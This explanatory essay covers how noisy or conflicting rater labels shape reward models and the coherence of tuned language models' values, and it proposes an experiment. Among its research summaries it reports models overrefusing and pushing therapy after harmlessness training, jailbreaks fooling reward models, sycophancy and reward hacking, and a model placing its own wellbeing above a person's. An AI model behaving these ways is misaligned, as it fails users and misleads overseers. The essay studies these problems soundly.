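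Children can also ask questions and choose whom to ask. In Pasquini and colleagues' first experiment, children chose which of the two women would name each unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds picked the one with the better record about 80 to 85% of the time. The children learning Sillyspeak asked so many questions that the experimenter had to keep reminding them that she didn't speak it either. A standard reward model can't ask a rater about two labels that seem to conflict, so someone at the company would have to notice the conflict and ask.

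## What a model learns from contradictory labels

A reward model can't get clarification from raters, but its behavior is much easier to predict than a child's. For simple patterns of disagreement, we can calculate its scores with a little arithmetic. The calculations below assume plentiful labels and a reward model that can give each response any score. Neither condition holds in practice, so experiments are needed to show how closely real reward models match these calculations.

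### Mistakes that fall at random

Suppose 90% of raters would choose the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker over the blunt one if they made no mistakes, but slips flip 16% of the labels. The sympathetic reply then wins

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772,

or about 77% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Without slips it would be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With them it is ln(0.772/0.228), or 1.22. The sympathetic reply keeps its lead, but the lead is smaller.

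The same thing happens at any error rate below one half. If a fraction e of labels flips, a response's lead over an even split shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size. Here, a lead of 40 percentage points shrinks to 27. The lead reverses only if more than half of the labels flip.

Labelling errors shrink large gaps between responses more than small ones. With 16% of labels flipped, a response that 60% of careful raters would choose gets a fitted lead of 0.27 instead of 0.41, about a third less. One that 99% would choose gets 1.61 instead of 4.60. Even a unanimous favourite wins only 84% of its comparisons, so its fitted lead can't exceed 1.66. A reward model trained on these labels would still rank a dreadful response below a good one, but it would underestimate how much worse the dreadful one is.

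Errors also make labels less informative. When two responses are close in quality, the number of labels needed to find the better one grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Compared with error-free labels, that is about twice as many at an error rate of 16%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

All this assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes instead that the chance of a flip depends on the content of the pair. If raters flip most labels on pairs where the worse response is long and impressive, they share a bias that more labels won't remove.

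### Groups that want different things

Now suppose that raters make no mistakes but belong to two groups. The first group, 60% of raters, ranks three responses A, B, C, from best to worst. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the response in each row beats each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
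| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

Most raters rank response A first, and it beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But if the developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs, B gets the highest score. With C's score set at 0, A scores about 1.24 and B about 1.55, so the model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do.

Fitting minimizes a penalty, which is lowest when each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of total wins. Everyone prefers B to C, so B wins more comparisons than A and gets a higher score.

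The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting always ranks responses this way if raters compare all pairs equally often. Their proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the month in which they worked, or the instructions in force at the time.

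The Borda result isn't obviously unfair, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40% of raters. But if the developer hadn't generated C, A would have won by 60 to 40, so the choice of which responses to compare can change the winner without any rater changing their mind. The example resembles InstructGPT's training, in which raters ranked several responses to one prompt. When raters see only two responses to each prompt, a third response can affect the outcome only indirectly, through what the reward model learns from similar responses to other prompts.

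Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for students from poorer families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many labels it has. But if the hidden influences spread the value of every response in the same way, the fitted scores do rank responses by average value.

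### Preferences that go in circles

In the next case, three equal groups of raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a paradox that Condorcet knew of.

Each response wins as often as it loses, so all three get the same score. The reward model predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if raters had flipped coins. The same happens when a single rater's preferences form a cycle among a sympathetic reply, a blunt reply and a joke.

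If the groups are unequal, the tie breaks. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, B scores highest, A comes second and C comes last, even though 60% of raters still prefer C to A. The reward model's ranking has no cycle, so in this narrow sense it is more coherent than the raters as a group.

### From a narrow lead to near-certainty

Unlike the reward model, the language model has to generate text. It is usually tuned to maximize the average reward score minus β times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A small β means a weak penalty for moving away. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives this objective for a perfect reward model.

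The best solution follows from a balancing argument. Moving a sliver of probability from response B to response A raises the average score in proportion to r_A − r_B. It also changes the penalty, by an amount that depends on how much each response's probability has already moved. At the best point, the two effects cancel, which gives

tuned odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Put another way, the tuned model produces each response with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

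If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the fitted gap is ln(1.5), or 0.405. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either response. The tuned model then writes A 60% of the time with β at 1, matching the raters, and 69% of the time with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, the gap becomes 4.05, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the tuned model writes A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

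Random error cut the sympathetic reply's lead from 2.20 to 1.22 in the earlier example, but at β = 0.1 even the smaller lead gives odds of nearly 200,000 to 1. Optimization therefore removes the error's practical effect. In the example with two groups, the tuned model would write B about 95% of the time, although most raters prefer A. When preferences form a perfect cycle, the replies score equally, so the odds remain those learned from the earlier training text.

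When labels are split almost evenly, small changes in who does the rating have large effects on the model. In the earlier example, a blunt refusal gets 48% of labels when one group supplies a fifth of them and 60% when that group supplies half. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting odds, the model would refuse bluntly 31% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, and developers usually stop before reaching it. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model wrote the favoured response only 1% of the time and the other 99%, the same 60–40 split at β = 0.1 would raise the favoured response to only 37%. But Bai and colleagues did observe an effect in the predicted direction. RLHF tended to make their model's output less varied, and they gave raters several versions of the model at once partly to offset this.

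Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study shows how much information can be lost by keeping only one winner per prompt. Each prompt had three responses, labelled A, B and C. If only the most accepted response counts, A wins 57 of the 107 prompts, B wins 36 and C wins 14. Yet a majority accepted A for 79 prompts, B for 80 and C for 73. A's lead may be partly an accident. Only three people judged each prompt, so many responses must have tied for first place, and the rule for breaking ties was arbitrary. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, but tuning one towards a single winner could make a tie-break look like a strong preference.

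### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can test the effects of random error by deliberately corrupting labels. Gao and colleagues at Google did this in 2024 with models that are small by today's standards. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. Simulated raters then compared pairs of responses, and between 5% and 50% of their labels contradicted those scores. The researchers used DPO to tune a language model with 770 million parameters on these labels, then counted how often the reward model scored its responses higher than the starting model's.

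The win rate fell faster as labeling errors became more common. Another 10 points of error lowered it by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when the error rate was above 40%. The tuned model still beat the starting model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, and just under half the time with 50% wrong. This is consistent with how the margin of correct over wrong labels shrinks, halving between error rates of 40% and 45% and disappearing at 50%.

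Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error. In one, every label had the same chance of flipping. In another, flips were more common when the two responses had similar scores. In the third, simulated raters judged by scores that were slightly off. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. None represented a group of raters with its own stable preferences, so the experiment supports the optimistic view of random error but doesn't show whether that view also applies to differences in taste.

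Two common ways of making training more cautious, using a larger β and randomly switching off more of the network, generally did not help. Discarding the labels that seemed least certain helped with some kinds of error.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It replaces some or all of the training labels with random ones and measures how often the reward model picks the better response on RewardBench, a standard test. The model scores 84% with clean labels, 76% when half of the labels are random, and 53%, close to chance, when all of them are. A random label is right about half the time, so the model scores 76% with about a quarter of its labels wrong. Accuracy falls least on safety questions, where it stays at 74% or above unless every label is random, possibly because the two responses usually differ more obviously.

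How these results apply to real datasets depends on what counts as an error. Gao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in practice at 20–40%, but they count a label as wrong whenever it differs from a reference such as an expert's verdict. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset are noisy, and warns that reward models memorize the erroneous patterns.

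That 39% can't all be random error. If 39% of labels had been flipped at random, no model could predict more than 61% of them, yet one of Bai and colleagues' reward models predicted between 67% and 74% of held-out labels from the same project. Either the estimate is too high or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as a shared preference for long answers or a consistent reading of "helpful" that differs from the estimate's reference standard.

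### Pairs that divide real raters

The arithmetic suggests that a reward model should be less confident about pairs on which raters split. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained some on the majority verdict for each pair and others on every rater's label, then measured the probability each reward model gave to the response it scored higher. The table shows the averages for new pairs from MultiPref.

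| Type of pair | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% | 69% |

The reward models favoured one response in disputed pairs about as strongly as they favoured the winner in pairs where raters agreed. This isn't surprising for the models trained on majority labels, because a vote of three to one produces the same label as a vote of four to none, and the label doesn't record the dissent.

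The second column is harder to explain, because the individual labels do record the split. Including them made the reward model less sure about pairs in general, not disputed pairs in particular. This is probably because the test pairs were new, so the model had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. A few thousand training pairs may not be enough to learn that.

Training on every label did make the reward model's overall confidence more accurate. The model gave the response it preferred an average probability of 65% and correctly predicted about 65% of individual raters' choices. The model trained on majority verdicts gave its preferred response an average probability of 76% but was right only 66% of the time. These comparisons are rough because ties may enter the two measures differently. In HelpSteer2, the confidence of the model trained on every label was slightly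 lower on disputed pairs (68%) than on agreed ones (72%), so it did reflect disagreement to a small extent.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed three people 150 pairs of responses and asked them to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer and 0.57 on questions with several good answers. Part of the gap arose because more of the second group came from datasets the model hadn't trained on. On datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The sample is small, and three people's guesses about the public are a weak substitute for asking the public, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding.

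### Helpfulness and red-teaming labels

Anthropic's labels are a real example of two conflicting standards in one dataset, since raters doing red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour) picked the worse response while others picked the better one. Bai and colleagues' reward model handled both tasks, but many early language models tuned against it gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

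Bai and colleagues think that these models had overlearned harmlessness and underlearned helpfulness. A model can score well on a dangerous request just by declining, which is much easier than helping people well. The way they collected labels made this worse. Red-teaming raters always picked the more harmful response, so each conversation became more harmful, and the data contained hardly any excellent replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain what is wrong with the request or try to talk the user out of it. As a result, the reward model learned to avoid harmful replies but didn't learn to recognize excellent ones.

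The researchers partly solved the problem by including more requests for help in the tuning. They also recommended that red-teaming raters choose the better response in future. The models applied one of the two standards too widely and quite consistently, so the failure doesn't look much like confusion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues later used Anthropic's data to study the conflict in the reward model itself. They collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time. A model trained only on harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time and predicted helpfulness labels with 68% accuracy, compared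 with 73% for the model trained only on helpfulness.

The text of an ordinary prompt usually shows which standard applies, but jailbreaks work partly by hiding that cue. However, the researchers tested only the reward models' scores and didn't tune chatbots on them.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution should be wide when hidden context matters. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models this way, the text explained, by their measure, 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when they combined the two. The models' predictions reflected the conflict between the two sets of labels even though no one had flagged it.

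Detection made the reward model safer only when the researchers judged each response by the low end of its distribution. Judged by the averages of their distributions, the new models preferred the harmful response to jailbreaks 31% or 32% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary combined model. Using the low end reduced those figures to 20% and 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell about two points below the ordinary model's. This method also penalizes any divisive response, so it might well reject the information about Pell Grants, which most users in that example find slightly annoying.

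Zhang and colleagues built reward models that learn from every rater's label and from how strongly each rater felt. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, these models correctly identified which was disputed 58% to 65% of the time, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. Most of the new models predicted raters' choices about as well as ordinary ones. The main drawback is that the method needs several labels for each training pair, and most developers have paid for only one.

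Padmakumar and colleagues tried to avoid that expense by having a language model imitate ten raters. They required a bigger gap between the scores when the imitated raters agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers and barely changed on the others. They acknowledge mixed evidence on whether a language model's varied answers resemble the variety among real people.

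Another remedy is to train a separate reward model for each rater. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each user's labels. In the example with two groups, some of these models would rank A first and others B, and each would match its own user's preference. But each model needs enough labels. InstructGPT's raters supplied thousands of comparisons each, while the 6,400 raters behind HelpSteer3-Preference supplied roughly 20 to 30 each, if they shared the work equally. Developers could pool similar raters if they can tell which ones are similar. They must still decide whose reward model to use for a new user, or how to combine them all, which brings back the original conflict.

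Combining preferences also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example with two groups, raters who rank the responses A, B, C could falsely claim to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them did so, B would lose enough comparisons for A to come first. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can do far more damage under one existing method for pooling diverse preferences. By exaggerating a preference about some feature that nobody really cares about, that rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

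Any method that gives none of its k raters a reason to lie will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof relies on a theorem that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one voter's choice or choose between two fixed options. This is the worst case, and the loss could be much smaller in ordinary cases.

Another approach is to estimate how much each rater values each feature of a response and take the median across raters, with some allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters value brevity at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.4 and the median is 2. If the last rater claims to value it at 100, the average jumps to 21.6 but the median stays at 2. Raters still have a slight incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each rater supplies more labels.

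The median also has drawbacks. If two of the five raters value brevity at 5 and the other three at 0, the median is 0, which ignores the two completely. The guarantees also assume that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that a model can adjust each feature independently. Neither assumption is obviously true of written text. Finally, part of the guaranteed limit on error grows with the number of raters, so keeping that part constant when the number of raters doubles would take about four times as many labels from each rater.

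All these methods have to distinguish mistaken labels from sincere ones, which often can't be done from the labels alone. *When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that raters share one underlying intention and that errors flip some of their labels, so it estimates how likely each flip is and corrects for it. But the sympathetic reply won 77% of the time, and its losses could be raters' mistakes or the sincere preferences of a minority. If they are sincere, the correction would suppress the minority's preferences.

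### Blurred, one-sided or dependent on context

When a rater's choices vary at random from day to day, the reward model learns a smaller gap between the scores of better and worse responses. The better response still scores higher, so strong optimization still strongly favors it. Such a rater resembles a parent whose reactions vary by chance. This is the least worrying kind of inconsistency as long as labels are plentiful.

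Raters with stable but opposite tastes produce a one-sided standard. The reward model learns a single ranking, which may not match even the majority's first choice, and optimization turns a modest lead in that ranking into a preference the model follows almost every time. Changing the instructions halfway through has the same effect, because the reward model's training data doesn't show which labels came first. The side with more labels tends to prevail. The resulting model may be unfair to the minority, but it will behave quite consistently.

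When conflicting labels correspond to differences visible in the prompt, the model can learn to behave differently in different contexts. This is the closest it comes to a child who knows he may swear around his mother but not his grandmother. It works only when the cue is present, which is why jailbreaks are a problem.

None of these cases produces a reward model with circular preferences. Incoherence is more likely to arise when the simplifying assumptions fail. A real reward model has to generalize from cases that are only roughly alike. If one rater favors sympathy towards the nervous speaker and another opposes it towards the nervous job applicant, the model might learn that job applicants should get less sympathy, a distinction neither rater intended.

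## How coherent models' values are, and whether the raters are the cause

Researchers have tested whether finished language models have coherent values. The results depend heavily on the test, and finding an inconsistency is easier than tracing it to the raters.

### Four tests

Value coherence has four parts, and the replies to the nervous speaker can supply a test for each:

- Stable under rewording: ask the model whether the sympathetic or the blunt reply is better, then ask again in other words and with the replies in the opposite order. It should choose the same reply.
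- Free of cycles: if it prefers the sympathetic reply to the blunt one, and the blunt one to a joke, it should prefer the sympathetic reply to the joke.
- Alike in like cases: make the speaker more anxious. If the model chose sympathy for the calmer speaker, it should choose sympathy again.
- Matched by action: write to the model as the nervous speaker, and see whether it sends the kind of reply it called better.

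Here, a model "prefers" a reply if it picks that reply more often. A model that chose by coin flip would still pass some of these tests. It would repeat its choice half the time, and only a quarter of its triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices form a cycle.

Coherent values can also be bad. A model would pass all four tests if it ranked people by nationality however the question was worded, without cycles, and acted on that ranking.

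### Preferences that fit one scale

The best-known evidence that models have coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models which of two imagined outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". For each model, they then fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome and checked how well the scores predicted the model's choices. The method closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but it allows choices about some outcomes to be noisier than choices about others.

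The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Some of these coherent preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's.

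Training a model to be more consistent doesn't reliably fix such problems. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), this training increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 19.8% in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning. The same training reduced reward hacking (gaming the scoring system) by 16%.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, which can hide instability. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, its pooled answers split evenly, so it looks indifferent. A good fit to one scale therefore doesn't show that a model passes the rewording test.

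### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They then reversed the order of the possible answers or had the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries.

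They also had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions. This is weaker evidence of instability, since a model that works through its reasons may reach a better judgment.

Khan and colleagues then repeated the comparison of lives using GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale included "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

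Perhaps forcing a choice created a preference where none existed, as with survey respondents who answer questions they have no opinion about. Or GPT-4o may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer but still lean one way when it can't give that answer. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Forced choices between equally valued options also don't easily explain a rate of ten lives to one, because a model that valued all lives equally should save nine people over one. But GPT-4o's choices may have depended mostly on the countries' names and little on the numbers.

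Later work supports the general warning about formats. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models to judge offers numerically, using several types of question. No model's answers fitted a single set of dollar values, and changing the type of question sometimes reversed which offer a model preferred.

### Better versions of the same thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting scores to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. Their instructions to the model give the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent.

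Each model then chose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers a decent generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome, so its rate of choosing the generator should never fall as the generator improves. These comparisons gave 3,000 series of seven rates per model.

| Model | Series that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
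|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

The average across the 16 configurations was 59.5%. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less so.

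The test fails a series for a single small dip, even if the series otherwise rises, and most series did rise overall. But a model that rejects the generator every time, however good the generator gets, produces seven zeros and passes. This may make Opus 4.6 look more coherent than it is, because its rates stayed notably flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its series showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

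### One ranking or several

Some studies find few cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices scored between 0.957 and 1 for avoiding them. But the models failed another standard test, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. On moral questions, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that five models' choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of 60 sets. No model's choices did so in all 12 of its sets, which varied in the severity of the dilemma and the order of presentation.

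*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a stricter test of seven open-weight models. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with equally noisy scores implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly every model fell short of this on nearly every task, by more than chance would explain. The shortfall remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed, so varying them wasn't the cause.

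A model can fall short without having a cycle, though. Mazeika and colleagues' method lets noise differ between outcomes, so it can fit a model that picks A over C only 75% of the time, but not a real cycle like one Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

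Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several coherent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. Combining these rankings can produce cycles, just as combining the rankings of different groups of voters can. In most cases, this account predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. For the runaway car, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers. It resembled the most common human ranking and favored protecting children and pregnant women. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, and the method allowed at most five.

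The researchers suggest that the rankings come from the many people who wrote the pretraining text and from raters with different values, but they did not test this. But four of the seven models also needed several rankings to compare the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Raters' values can hardly explain that, so several rankings may be a sign of confusion about facts.

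### Stated preferences and actual work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models act on their stated preferences. They fitted scores to the choices of seven models, and the scores predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

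Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could do better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to try hard.

This may be a gap between the values the models state and how they act, but a conscientious translator would also work equally hard for either sponsor. However, judges preferred work done for a plainly harmful cause over work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. So the models seem to respond to some outcomes but not to treat everything they rank highly as a reason to try harder.

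### Causes other than raters

Developers use raters' judgments late in a model's training, after it has learned from text by millions of people who disagree. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different developers had increasingly similar preferences, and suspect this is because their pretraining text overlaps. Ajayi and colleagues also attribute the uneven results of their test to contradictions in that text. When models used reasoning, 89% of series about life and species never fell, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. But there were only four ladders of outcomes in the first category and three in the second, and raters probably disagree about personal freedom too.

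Written rules can also conflict. A specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, might require both kindness and frankness, with no rule for which the nervous speaker should get. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. It identified principles that contradict each other and others too vague to settle a case. Where models disagreed most with one another, they broke the specifications 5 to 13 times as often. Conflicting rules may cause both the disagreement and the violations, but so may the difficulty of the dilemmas. The study compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how often one model contradicts itself.

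Chance is another source of inconsistency. A language model normally draws each fragment of text at random, according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how widely answers scatter around their average. Suppose the target is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so none of its error comes from inconsistency. A model that answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half has the same squared bias and a variance of 4, so inconsistency accounts for 4/13, or 31%, of its error.

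Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The share of error due to inconsistency rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less inconsistent on easy questions but tended to be more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The share can rise even as a model improves. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the share rises from 31% to 67% while total error falls from 13 to 3.

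A model that fails at a programming task in a different way each time may still have stable values. The evidence on safety questions is more relevant. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Averaging several answers reduced variance without changing bias, much as pooling labels removes raters' random errors but not the errors they share.

Raters' mistakes could still add to this randomness if later optimization is too weak to offset the narrower gaps between scores.

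### Before and after tuning

One way to look for the raters' influence is to compare the same model before and after tuning, but the results conflict. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, were generally more consistent than their tuned versions. The tuned version of Llama 3 was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia, while the base version showed no such contrast.

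*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports the opposite for another kind of consistency. It compared the values implied by models' short and long answers in five model families. Tuning improved the match, though it remained poor.

Ajayi and colleagues' scoring may have favoured the tuned version of GLM-4.5. Only 10% of series never fell in the base version, compared with 80% in the tuned version without reasoning. They scored the base version by its exact probabilities and the tuned version by 20 answers per comparison. An exact probability can dip slightly and fail the test, whereas 20 identical answers on two neighbouring steps produce a tie and pass.

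Even a fair comparison would mix the effects of preference labels and example answers, because tuning usually includes both. *Value Drifts* (2025) separated these effects in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Training on example answers generally established a model's values, and preference tuning rarely changed them much. If this holds for commercial models, disagreement between raters can do only limited harm. But people write many of the example answers, and they may disagree too.

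A loss of coherence during preference tuning would not show that disagreement among raters caused it, because a single rater who consistently applied an odd rule might cause the same loss. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to train some models on consistent labels and others on contradictory labels for the same prompts, then compare their coherence. No published study appears to have done this.

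*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) comes closest to testing whether disagreement among raters makes models' values less coherent, but it did not test coherence itself. It compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on every rating, including contradictory ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, and nearly six times as much as training only on cases where raters fully agreed.

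*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) examined conflicting labels in DPO. The labels partly cancelled each other out, and the model moved further from the minority's choices as training went on. This fits the prediction that opposed groups produce a one-sided model, but the study did not test coherence either.

### The missing experiment

A good experiment would change the pattern of raters' mistakes while keeping the number of mistakes the same. Suppose that in 60% of training pairs, only one reply contains a factual error. The other 40% compare a sympathetic reply with a candid one, half of them about personal troubles and half about work. Under the reference standard, the right answer is the sympathetic reply for personal troubles and the candid reply for work.

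Researchers could then label the same pairs in three ways:

- A steady rater spots every factual mistake and always prefers sympathy.
- Many error-prone raters follow the reference standard but choose wrongly on a random 20% of pairs.
- Two opposed groups of equal size spot every factual mistake, but one always prefers sympathy and the other always prefers candour.

Every rater is right 80% of the time. The steady rater, for example, is right on all of the factual pairs (60% of the total) and half of the others (another 20%).

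The groups must agree about some things for their labels to differ from those of the error-prone raters. If 80% of labels came from people who always followed the standard and 20% from people who always contradicted it, the labels would look just like the error-prone raters'.

The starting model, the number of labels and the training method should stay the same. *Value Drifts* reports that different methods of preference tuning produced different values from identical data. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the design is practical, describing 36 RLHF runs in groups of six, with only the reward model differing within each group. Repeating each run with different random settings would show how much results vary by chance, and a model trained on error-free labels would show how much harm the labeling mistakes do.

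The researchers would then give each model the four tests on new prompts, with ordinary random sampling and again with the model always choosing its likeliest next fragment. There are at least four hypotheses:

| Part of coherence | Contradiction muddles values | Pooling removes random errors | An even split leaves a gap | The causes lie elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable under rewording | Worse with error-prone raters and with opposed groups | Error-prone raters do as well as the steady rater | Opposed groups do worse, but only on tone | All alike, and steadier without random sampling |
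| Free of cycles | More cycles with both | Equally few cycles | Slightly more cycles on tone, where scores nearly tie | All alike, with most cycles on subjects that confused the starting model |
| Alike in like cases | More unexplained reversals with both | Equally few reversals | Opposed groups leave the starting model's quirks in place | All alike, with the same reversals as before preference tuning |
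| Matched by action | Models praise one kind of reply and write another | An equally good match | A poor match on tone only | All alike, and worse on long tasks |

The second and fourth hypotheses both predict that error-prone raters will not especially damage coherence, but they can be distinguished by measuring the models' accuracy. If pooling works, the model trained by error-prone raters should learn to be sympathetic about personal troubles and candid about work, while the steady rater's model is sympathetic about both. The steady rater's model would be coherent but wrong about half of the cases involving tone.

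Another version could split the opposed groups 70–30 instead of evenly. Every rater would still be right 80% of the time, but the labels on tone would favour one side. If an even split does harm by leaving a gap, the 70–30 model should be more coherent than the evenly split one. If contradiction itself does harm, the 70–30 model should still be clearly less coherent than the steady rater's model.

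Researchers would need about 700 test items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 10% to 15%, before allowing for differences between runs. Simulated raters would make the labels cheap and let researchers set exact error rates, but people don't make mistakes at a fixed rate, so a second round should use human raters.

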